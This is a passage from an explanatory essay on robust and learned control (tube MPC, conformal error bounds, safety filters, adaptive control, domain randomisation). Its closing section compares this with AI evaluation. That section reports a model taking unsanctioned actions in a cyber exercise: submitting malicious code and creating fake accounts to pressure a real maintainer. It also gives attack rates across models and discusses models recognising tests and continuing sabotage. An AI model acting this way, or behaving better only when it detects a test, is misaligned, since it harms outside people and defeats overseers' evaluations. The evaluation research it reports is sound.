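| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The planner now only has to leave room for the tube. The real state can differ from the planned state by up to 0.2, so the limit on the planned state tightens from 1 to 0.8. The correction can use up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the input, so the limit on the planned input tightens from 0.5 to 0.4. If an ordinary planner respects these tighter limits, the real plant stays within the original ones for any errors within their bound. The computation is about as hard as for ordinary MPC.

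The tube's width depends on the correction rule. In this example, changing the gain from −0.5 to −1 would halve the width and still use only 0.1 of the input. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) replaces the fixed gain with a rule that a computer optimises to make the tube narrow.

Planning limits can tighten more for plants with more states. Rawlings and colleagues also consider a plant with two states, position and velocity, where each is subject to errors of up to 0.1 and both states and the input have limits of 1. With their correction rule, the limit on the planned position drops from 1 to about 0.45.

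If the model error in the first example reaches 0.5, the tube extends 1.0 on each side and both tightened limits are zero, so the plan can only stay at x = 0. Above 0.5, no controller can guarantee the limit, because a steady error of that size would exceed the largest permitted input.

### Always having another plan

A planner can also fail by steering the system into a state from which no permitted plan exists. For example, a car approaching a wall too fast can still be within its limits but no longer able to stop in time. Tube MPC rules this out through recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step, as long as errors stay within the bound.

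The proof shifts the current plan forward by deleting its first step, which has already happened, and adding one at the end. The added step exists because the current plan ends in the terminal set, where a permitted input keeps the nominal state inside the set. The real state is still within 0.2 of the shifted plan, so the shifted plan is a valid solution. The planner can always use it if it doesn't find a better one.

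The proof assumes that a solution exists at the start and that the error stays within its bound at every step. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves recursive feasibility under such conditions for chaotic systems, using a model identified from data. In *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025), the tube shrinks as new data narrow down the possible models, which makes the first solution easier to find.

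When the bound is itself a statistical estimate, recursive feasibility can be guaranteed only with some probability. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) estimates both the distribution of the errors and the range they can cover from data. If each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being too narrow, the theorem guarantees recursive feasibility with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

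### Error bounds for learned models

With a learned model f̂, the plant is

x⁺ = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u)

and the model error ε takes the place of w. For linear models, coarse-ID control bounds the error in a few matrices. The error of a neural network can differ from one state to the next, and engineers bound it in several ways.

A Gaussian process can be used instead of a neural network to predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows farther away, so an engineer can set the tube's width to, for example, three standard deviations. The resulting bound is probabilistic. It assumes that the noise model is right and that the plant varies about as smoothly as implied by the kernel, a function the engineer chooses. Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation for large data sets.

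A deterministic bound requires a limit on how fast the error can change. If the error is at most 0.1 at a data point and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at distance d from that point it is at most 0.1 + Ld. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) presents K-DAREK, a network with a computable bound of this kind. K-DAREK passes each input through a small neural network with a controlled Lipschitz constant, then through splines, which are smooth curves that pass through selected training points. The bound grows with the distance to the nearest of these points.

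On real data sets, including one of property prices, errors never exceeded K-DAREK's bound, whereas up to 8.2 per cent exceeded the bound of an earlier version. In a simulation of several agents avoiding one another, K-DAREK reduced collisions from an average rate of 1.8 per cent to 1.1 per cent but did not eliminate them. The guarantee also requires the Lipschitz constant of the true function. The steepest change observed in the data gives a lower limit for this constant, but an upper limit has to come from physics or judgement.

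Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic bound on a model's error without requiring a kernel or a Lipschitz constant. Suppose an engineer tests the model on 99 transitions that it was not trained on and sorts the errors by size. If the next error is exchangeable with these, meaning that shuffling the order of all 100 would make no statistical difference, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. Under this condition, the bound holds for any model and any distribution of errors.

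Like the scenario approach, conformal prediction covers most cases but not all, and the cases it misses may lie in the states the planner visits most often.

### Overriding a learned policy

Engineers can also use an error bound to supervise a learned policy without changing the policy itself. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes the action only if it could lead the system to break a limit.

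Suppose x = 0.75 in the example and the policy proposes u = 0.3. With a model error of up to 0.1, the next state could be as high as 1.15. The filter replaces 0.3 with 0.15, the closest input that keeps the next state at or below 1. Checking one step ahead is enough here because, from any state within the limits, some permitted input keeps the next state within them.

A one-step check would come too late for the car approaching a wall. A predictive safety filter uses tube MPC to check that a backup plan will still exist after the proposed action. If none will, the filter searches for the nearest action that leaves one, and it can always follow the previous backup plan. The policy can then be a neural network with no proven properties, because the guarantee comes from the filter and its error bound.

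### From camera images to a tube

The methods so far need a state that sensors can measure, but a robot that handles a rope may have only a camera. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine conformal prediction with tube planning for this case:

1. One neural network compresses each image into 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task. These numbers and their latest changes serve as the state.
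2. A second network predicts the next state from the current state and the action.
3. Conformal prediction bounds the prediction error, and this bound sets the tube's width.
4. A classifier, trained on labelled images from a simulator, separates safe states from unsafe ones. Conformal prediction sets its threshold so that it misses few unsafe states.
5. The planner keeps the whole tube among the safe states and inside a region that contains about 90 per cent of the calibration data.

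The planner also optimises the correction rule together with the plan. It does this with system level synthesis, a method that directly describes how each error affects all later states and inputs.

Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with a safety limit. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to carry a rope past an obstacle. The table shows how often each method stayed within the limit:

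| Task | Tube planner | Same planner without a tube | Learned safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The tube made a large difference in the two harder tasks. It also made the rope planner more cautious, and the rope reached its goal in 89 per cent of trials with the tube, compared with 92 per cent without it. The learned filter relied on a network that estimates whether the robot can still recover from a given state. With the rope, this network failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Classical filters avoid this problem, but they need known dynamics and a hand-written description of what is unsafe.

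Each task had only 35 trials with the tube planner. Even with no failures on a task, a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent would be plausible. The cube planner broke the limit in two trials.

The theorem guarantees that the true state stays in the tube for one whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. For a plan of T steps, the designer allows a failure probability of δ/T at each step. The experiments used a failure level of 10 per cent for the arm and the cube and 40 per cent for the rope, but Nath and colleagues do not say whether these levels apply to each step or to the whole plan. If 40 per cent applies to a whole plan of ten steps, the guarantee for the rope is only 60 per cent. If it applies to each step, the failure probabilities add up to more than 1 and there is no guarantee. The rope's perfect safety record in the experiments is therefore much better than the theorem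 guarantees. Nath and colleagues also do not report how often the true state stayed inside the tube, which would test the theorem more directly.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, because the calibration data came from the same recorded runs as the training data, whereas the planner chooses its own actions during a test. Keeping the plan inside the region the data cover helps, but the planner may still visit some parts of that region far more often than the recorded runs did.

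Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the planner without the tube or the safety limits. In simulation, the tube planner took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, while the training data for the cube and the rope contain one step every 0.05 seconds.

### Outside the data

Suppose the model of the earlier plant, with |x| ≤ 1, is a network trained only on states between −0.5 and 0.5. Its error is at most 0.1 in that range, but the true error is 0.3 at x = 0.8, where there are no data.

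If the engineer applies the bound of 0.1 everywhere, the planner may hold the state at 0.8, and the first error can then take the state to 1.1. No permitted plan starts within 0.2 of that state, so the planner reports that it has no solution, but the plant has already broken the limit. Ordinary conformal prediction fails in the same way because it computes the bound once from the calibration data and does not widen it elsewhere.

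A bound that grows with distance makes the planner more careful, and how careful depends on the assumed growth:

| Assumed growth of the error per unit of distance | Furthest permitted plan | Bound at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Only the last row allows for the true error at 0.8. Under that row's assumption, the tube around any plan beyond 0.3 would reach states with larger errors, which would keep widening it past any finite width. The planner therefore keeps the real state within the range of the data. In the second row, the assumed growth is too small, so the guarantee is invalid, even though this plan never reaches 0.8. The engineer cannot tell which row is right from the data between −0.5 and 0.5.

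Sometimes a robot has to leave the region that its data cover. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, use a weighted form of conformal prediction for this. It gives more weight to calibration points near the planned state and less to distant ones. Over a plan of T steps, the probability that every error stays within its bound is at least

1 − Σ (αₖ + 2Dₖ + γₖ)

αₖ is the failure probability that the designer allows at step k. Dₖ measures how much the errors at the planned state differ in distribution from those at the calibration points, averaged with the same weights. γₖ accounts for the real state being elsewhere in the tube.

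Over ten steps with αₖ = 0.01, ignoring γₖ, the guarantee is 90 per cent if the distributions match. It falls to 50 per cent if Dₖ is 0.02 at each step, and at 0.05 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Engineers can't measure Dₖ where they have no data, so they may not know which case applies.

Giving distant points less weight makes Dₖ smaller but leaves less evidence for the bound. Suppose the weight halves with each unit of distance and there are 1,000 calibration points, all 7 units away. Their total weight is 7.8, but a 90 per cent bound requires at least 9, so the method returns an infinite bound and the planner has no solution.

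In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, the weighted method was safer than planning with a fixed bound or no bound, especially outside the data. It also updates the bounds with measurements made during the run, so a robot that moves slowly beyond its data can collect the evidence it needs for its next steps. But if a gust carries a quadcopter far outside its data, the quadcopter needs a fallback that does not depend on the learned model.

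## Are learned controllers fragile in the way LQG was?

Tubes and safety filters protect a system from errors in its learned model. Many learned controllers have no such protection, and engineers train them only to do well on average. LQG also optimised an average, and a gain error of about one per cent could destabilise it. Learned controllers can fail in the same way if their training doesn't represent errors in the plant. But controllers trained on many varied plants now work on real robots, although without a guarantee.

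### Adaptive control in the early 1980s

An adaptive controller learns by adjusting its own gains while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots that worked across a wide range of flight conditions. By the late 1970s theorists had proved several adaptive algorithms stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which determines how quickly its response falls at high frequencies. Any lag left out of the designer's model makes this assumption false.

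Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can then happen. Their model of the plant is

dy/dt = −y + 2u

and the controller should make y follow a reference system with output y_M, which responds smoothly to the command r. The controller uses two gains, u = k₁r − k₂y, and adjusts them according to the error e = y − y_M:

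dk₁/dt = −er
dk₂/dt = ey

The real plant has an additional response, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which at low frequencies acts like a delay of 0.13 seconds. The model is stable for every positive k₂, but the real plant becomes unstable when k₂ exceeds 17. The simulations started with k₂ = 0.65:

| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | Stable |
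| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the loop lags by 180 degrees, so the adaptation reinforces the error it should remove. In the last row, the cause is a slow drift in k₂. The command is zero, so the error equals the measured output, and dk₂/dt is the square of that output, which means k₂ can never decrease. Feedback reduces a constant disturbance but doesn't eliminate it, so k₂ keeps rising until it passes 17. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Halving it makes the drift take about four times as long.

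Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Researchers then proposed several repairs. One keeps the algorithm but requires persistent excitation, meaning commands varied enough to reveal the right gains. In the journal version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accept that this may solve some of the problems but warn that it is not "a panacea". The commands must vary mainly at low frequencies, because high-frequency commands are among the causes of the instability.

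Other repairs change the adaptation rule. For example, a small leak pulls the gain back towards zero:

dk₂/dt = ey − 0.01k₂

With this leak, the gain in the last row of the table would settle near 5.8, well below the limit of 17, but the leak also pulls the gain away from its best value when there is no disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages extreme parameter values. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, instead use projection, which stops each gain at the edge of a chosen range. They prove robustness to neglected dynamics for linear plants whose full state is measured.

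### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's plant

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learning algorithm would find a fragile controller without being given the plant's equations. They used a version of Doyle's LQG example with 0.1-second time steps. The algorithm improved the policy's four parameters by gradient steps from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated each policy's expected reward exactly, whereas a real learner would estimate it from trials.

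| Controller | Average cost | Stable gains | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.963 to 1.011 | 0.33° |

The learned policy has a cost about 8 per cent higher than the optimal controller's and is nearly as fragile. The similar fragility is expected because both methods minimise the same cost function.

Doyle's plant is an extreme case, so the paper also tests a simplified flexible aircraft, using a policy too simple to reproduce the LQG controller exactly. Over 25 training runs, the learned policies had costs 4 to 18 per cent above the optimum, but their robustness varied much more. The least robust policy tolerated gain changes of only 1.3 per cent, and the most robust tolerated 31 per cent. An engineer could not reliably tell fragile policies from robust ones by cost alone.

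Adding more process noise during training makes the policy for Doyle's plant more fragile, as it does with LQG. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiply each command by 1 + δ before it reaches the plant, where δ is a random number between −b and b. Policies that destabilise the plant for some values of δ receive a poor average reward. In both examples, raising b from 0 to 0.4 increased the stability margins and the cost.

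Small neglected lags cause similar trouble on less contrived plants. In *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding a small extra time constant to a servo motor meant that its controller had to respond much more slowly to keep its stability margins. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that succeeded in simulation but was brittle in the laboratory, largely because the model left out one damping parameter. A policy trained on a more accurate model worked on the hardware without further training.

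### Accuracy and robustness in perception

A controller that relies on a camera can also be too closely fitted to its training conditions. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) analyzes a linear filter that estimates a system's state from learned measurements. It defines the filter's sensitivity as the rate at which the mean squared error grows with the variance of the measurement noise, and proves that the lowest achievable sensitivity rises strictly as the designer demands a smaller error under the training conditions. The Kalman filter has the smallest such error, so it is at the most sensitive end of this trade-off.

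Take a position that changes at random by an amount with variance 0.1 at each step. At each step, the filter moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards the camera's measurement. In clear weather the measurement noise also has variance 0.1, but in rain it has variance 2.5:

| K | Mean squared error, clear | Mean squared error, rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (Kalman filter for clear weather) | 0.062 | 1.14 |
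| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.189 | 0.46 |

Lowering K to 0.5 improves robustness with only a small loss of accuracy in clear weather. The error there rises by 8 per cent, while the error in rain falls by 24 per cent. Further improvements in robustness add more error in clear weather, and K = 0.2 has a lower error than the other extreme only if the noise variance is at least five times what the designer expected.

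Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated vehicle following a set path. The controller with the Kalman filter tracked the path better when the noise was close to its training value, and the robust controller did better when the noise was much larger. The trade-off also appeared with realistic camera errors from a driving simulator, which do not follow the Gaussian distribution that the proof assumes.

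This is a milder problem than LQG's, because sensor noise cannot destabilise a linear loop. The theorem also covers only filters with a fixed K, so a filter that detected rain and lowered K could do well in both conditions.

### Safe behaviour on new tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, ask whether a learner that has seen the right controllers for its training tasks can work out the right ones for new tasks, and whether this is harder when the controller must be robust.

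A plant with one state shows why it might be:

x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w

The task is a number q that weights deviations in the cost qx² + u². For u = −kx, the worst-case gain from w is √(q + k²)/(1 − |0.5 − k|). The H-infinity controller minimises this gain by setting k = 2q for q up to 0.25 and k = 0.5 for larger q.

| Task q | LQR gain | H-infinity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
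| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Suppose a learner has seen only q = 0 and q = 1 and interpolates linearly between their gains. At q = 0.25, its gain is 44 per cent too low for LQR and 75 per cent too low for H-infinity control. The Lipschitz constant of the map from task to gain, which here is the map's steepest slope, is three times as large for H-infinity control as for LQR.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a general version for plants with several states, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ. The task is now a matrix Q that weights the deviations, while the weight R on control effort stays fixed. If K_safe(Q) is the H-infinity controller and K_LQR(Q) the ordinary one, then

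Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_LQR)

Here Lip is the Lipschitz constant, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a state. α lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the slowest-decaying part of the state is also the part that the input affects most strongly and with the least penalty. The theorem requires a plant that settles quickly on its own. It also requires A, B and D to be symmetric and to commute with one another and with R, which lets the proof split the plant into separate one-state problems. A milder condition excludes some degenerate cases.

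The factor in front of Lip(K_LQR) can be arbitrarily large, but only when ‖A‖ is small, which means the plant's state decays almost immediately and the plant hardly needs control. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the factor is nearly 5 at ‖A‖ = 0.05, but it is below 1 when ‖A‖ exceeds 0.24, and the theorem then no longer implies that the safe map is steeper. In numerical estimates on random plants with four or eight states, the safe map was consistently steeper, even when the plants violated the theorem's conditions.

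The theorem concerns Lipschitz constants, not learning itself, so Slutzky and colleagues also ran three experiments. In each, a "student" network learned to imitate a teacher on some tasks and then faced new ones:

- In the linear system, with ten states, the students learned either the gain matrix for each task or the individual actions.
- In the quadcopter simulation, the task was a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an adversary that pushed with up to 20 per cent of the quadcopter's weight.
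- In the customer-management software, the teacher was GPT-5.2 and the student a Llama model with one billion parameters. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number without ten digits. The student trained on 24 types of task and faced six new ones.

For the linear system and the quadcopter, the table gives the squared difference between student and teacher as a percentage of the teacher's squared output. For the language model, it gives the percentage of actions that did not match the teacher's exactly.

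| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, gains | H-infinity | 0.01% | 12.7% |
| Linear system, gains | LQR | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Linear system, actions | H-infinity | 0.02% | 40% |
| Linear system, actions | LQR | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Resists disturbances | 0.007% | 1.9% |
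| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Language model | Follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Language model | Ignores safety rules | 15.8% | 16.9% |

On training tasks, the students copied safe teachers about as well as they copied the others. On new tasks, they copied the safe teachers much less accurately. Success at new tasks and safe behaviour in new situations within familiar tasks are therefore both poor evidence that an agent will do new tasks safely. Developers have to test safety separately on types of task that they left out of training. Slutzky and colleagues also suspect that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough.

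They acknowledge that they studied only imitation, and that their theory covers only linear plants, resistance to disturbances and changes in Q. The experiments measure how closely the students copied their teachers, not how often a quadcopter entered a forbidden cube or an agent broke a rule. The theory also compares LQR with the most robust controller possible. Engineers usually accept a γ somewhat above the minimum, which brings the controller closer to LQR and should narrow the gap.

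Some systems don't need to learn the map. For a linear plant, a computer can solve the Riccati equation for each new task. A language model can receive the safety rules with its instructions, as the teacher did but the student did not.

### Training on many plants at once

Venkataraman and Seiler's random gains are a simple case of domain randomisation, which engineers now use widely to train robots in simulation. The policy has to do well on average over the random values. For the humanoid robots in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), the random values include masses, friction, motor control gains, delays and pushes.

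For the cart, designing for the delay-free model alone gave the unstable k = 20. If the design instead varies the delay evenly between 0 and 0.1 seconds, the gain with the lowest average cost is about 8.9, which is stable for every delay up to 0.18 seconds. But the result depends on the range of delays. If the engineer varies the delay only up to 0.05 seconds, the best gain is about 13, which gives the real cart a gain margin of only 1.2.

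*Zero-HLM* (2026) reports strong results from fine-tuning GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model, entirely on simulated data so that a humanoid robot could walk to objects and move them. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the robot completed 43 per cent of real-world tasks in the standard layout, about as many as with 100 real demonstrations. The developers then changed the robot's starting point, the table's position and the objects. In these trials, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations covering more layouts succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the policy trained on 100 real ones. Some of this advantage may come from the larger number of demonstrations, but a main attraction of simulation is that it can produce so many.

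Such results show that a learned policy can work on real hardware without a certificate. They are consistent with the lesson of LQG, because these policies were trained on the variation that LQG's cost function left out. Adversarial training also exposes policies to such variation, using deliberately chosen disturbances.

Domain randomisation can also worsen performance. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), the policy that runs on a real humanoid did worse than an idealised version that could not run on the robot, by 2.5 per cent at following movements, 11 per cent at reaching poses and 26 per cent at maximising chosen rewards. The two versions differ in other ways, so randomisation may not explain the whole gap. *ZEST* (2026) warns that too much variation can make policies overly conservative or aggressive.

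In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht (2026) points out that an average over random parameters is not a worst-case guarantee, and that it is unclear what the right distribution of, say, friction coefficients would be. In practice, engineers try the policy on the robot, see what goes wrong and add it to the simulator. *HuMBLE* (2026) added random bumps to the simulated ground after the first run of its policy on a Unitree G1 showed that the ankles were too stiff. Discovering a missing source of variation this way does little harm when the result is a stiff ankle on a laboratory robot, but it is much more dangerous when the result is an aircraft that becomes unstable in flight.

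## How does uncertainty about an AI model differ from uncertainty about a plant?

Engineers who train robots in simulation have equations of motion whose parameters they can vary. Developers of large language models have nothing comparable for the conversations and software their models will encounter. A robust control guarantee assumes that the engineer has a nominal model, knows which errors count as small, can bound them by measurement and can define failure formally. It also assumes that the plant behaves the same in tests and in service, and that acting on a sensor's reading doesn't change the sensor. All six assumptions hold less well for a language model. Better modelling could reduce the differences that are of degree, but it would not by itself remove those that are of kind.

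### A nominal model

An aircraft engineer can derive a nominal model from the laws of motion. An AI developer is better off in one respect, because a neural network is a computer program and the developer has every weight. But the developer lacks a much simpler description that still predicts the network's behaviour. The developer also lacks a model of the users, websites and other programs that respond to the network's output and so form part of the closed loop.

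Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, contrast explicit descriptions, such as differential equations, with the implicit ones that algorithms learn from data. They consider the move to implicit descriptions notably harder than control theory's earlier move from continuous to discrete time.

Perrier offers a toy model of training in the form that control theory needs:

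wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ
yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

Here w lists the network's weights, u is the update at each training step, and ξ and v are random noise. The output y is a score for the network's behaviour, such as its toxicity, and the known vector c gives each weight's effect on that score. Perrier suggests that developers could use LQG to choose the updates. But LQG has no guaranteed margins, so they would have to check what happens if c is wrong.

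Ignore the noise, and suppose each update moves the weights along c in proportion to the score's distance from its target. If the true effects are c̃ instead of c, each step multiplies that distance by

1 − k c̃ᵀc / ‖c‖²

where k is the controller gain. If c is right, the distance shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. If c̃ points more than 90 degrees away from c, every update makes the score worse. In a real network, c changes as the weights change, so a measured c is reliable only near the weights at which the developer measured it.

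Aircraft engineers face a milder version of this problem because the effect of a control surface changes with speed, and they solve it by modelling many flight conditions. A good simplified model of a neural network may also be possible, so this difference is one of degree.

### A norm in which errors are small

Robust control describes the unknown part of a plant as a block Δ of limited size. This description is useful only if errors of similar size have roughly similar effects, or if the engineer knows enough about the errors' structure to tell harmless ones from dangerous ones.

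Perrier's model shows why size alone says little about a large network. Suppose a network has a trillion weights with equal influence on the score, and c has length 1. Each entry of c is then one millionth in size. Now change every weight by 0.001:

| Signs of the changes | Norm of the change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | About 0.001 |
| All matched to the signs in c | 1,000 | 1,000 |

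The two changes have the same norm, but their effects differ by a factor of about a million. A guarantee for all changes of this norm must cover the second row, so it is far too pessimistic for random rounding errors. But developers can't ignore the second row, because training is designed to move weights in directions that change a score. Structured uncertainty sets could separate the two cases if researchers knew which directions matter.

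Inputs cause a similar difficulty because network certificates cover bounded changes in pixels or other numbers, not changes in meaning. Ullrich and colleagues warn that even small changes in the data distribution can have a significant effect. No known measure of distance between requests is small exactly when the requests should get the same answer. No one has proved that such a measure cannot exist, so this difference between AI models and plants is also one of degree, though a large one.

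### A bound that tests can supply

A linear plant's responses add up, so engineers can measure its response to single sine waves and predict its response to any mixture of them. A language model's responses don't add up in this way, so it may handle two requests safely on their own but fail when a user combines them.

Tests can still provide a statistical bound. If a developer draws 3,000 tasks at random and the model fails none of them, the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses, and the bound applies only if later tasks come from the same distribution.

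An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to obtain a bound that covers other situations. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on and the cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

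Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason its written reasoning gave when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
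| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its stated reasons suggest it might attack where an attack is easier. Its rate of zero therefore depends partly on the scenarios. The rate is also weak evidence about later versions, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had rates of 7 and 32 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues think increasing capability may explain part of this rise.

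Aircraft makers must also recheck their margins after a modification, but they can often calculate its effect on the control loop in advance. More tests, and more varied ones, would give AI developers better bounds, so this too is a difference of degree.

### A formal definition of failure

Engineers can define failure in a control loop as instability and check for it with equations. Perrier's example of a target for a language model is a toxicity score below some limit. Another program produces that score, so a guarantee about it protects people only as well as the program recognises toxic text.

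The word "stability" has no agreed meaning for AI systems. Ullrich and colleagues note that causality researchers use it for predictions that remain valid when the data change, while control engineers use it for the behaviour of a system over time. Their own definition of AI safety requires systems to "function as intended throughout their entire lifecycle", so applying it still requires someone to write down what the developers intend.

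Mythos 5 broke a rule against attacking anyone outside the exercise. Following that rule requires correctly judging who is outside. The real maintainer's project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which people write for AI coding assistants. Mythos 5 often inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call the inference invalid because a human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file.

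Engineers can avoid this judgement with a narrower rule, such as a list of network addresses that the model may contact. Ordinary software can enforce the list without deciding who is real. The difference from control engineering is one of degree for narrow rules like this, but one of kind for a general requirement such as "cause no harm". People disagree about what counts as harm, and a better model of the neural network can't settle that.

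### A plant that behaves the same under test

An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not the flight is a test. A language model receives information about its situation as part of its input, and its behaviour can depend on whether that information suggests a test.

In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. An alignment test checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but their reasoning mentioned such tests much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of testing explains the drop.

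A simple calculation shows how much awareness could hide. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, which happens in a share s of runs, and attacks at rate a in the others. Testers then observe an attack rate of (1 − s)a. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 per cent is consistent with all of the following:

| Share of runs recognised as tests | Attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
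| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 60% |

To hide an attack rate as high as Mythos 5's, the newer model would have to recognise almost every test. To understate its rate tenfold, it would have to recognise the test in only 90 per cent of runs. Testers can't tell which row of the table applies just by counting the runs in which the reasoning mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

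Believing that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse than it would in a real one. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it might attack less if its reasoning treated the targets as real. But in the original incident Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, so a model's belief that its targets are fake does not reliably protect real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes its environment as simulated.

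A model's answers to direct questions don't reliably show how it will act, so its behavior must also be observed. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting from a summary of the model's earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 pieces. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

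In separate tests of whether models continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so in 7 per cent of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. UK AISI similarly advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognise evaluations and the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour.

A model may behave differently in service than in tests even if it doesn't recognise the tests. The experiments with student networks suggested that safe behaviour can fail to carry over to new tasks, and training on more tasks might reduce that problem. Recognising tests is a different kind of problem, because the measurement changes the behaviour that the developer wants to measure. More realistic tests would help, but good results alone can't show whether a model behaves well in general or only in tests.

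### A sensor that stays accurate

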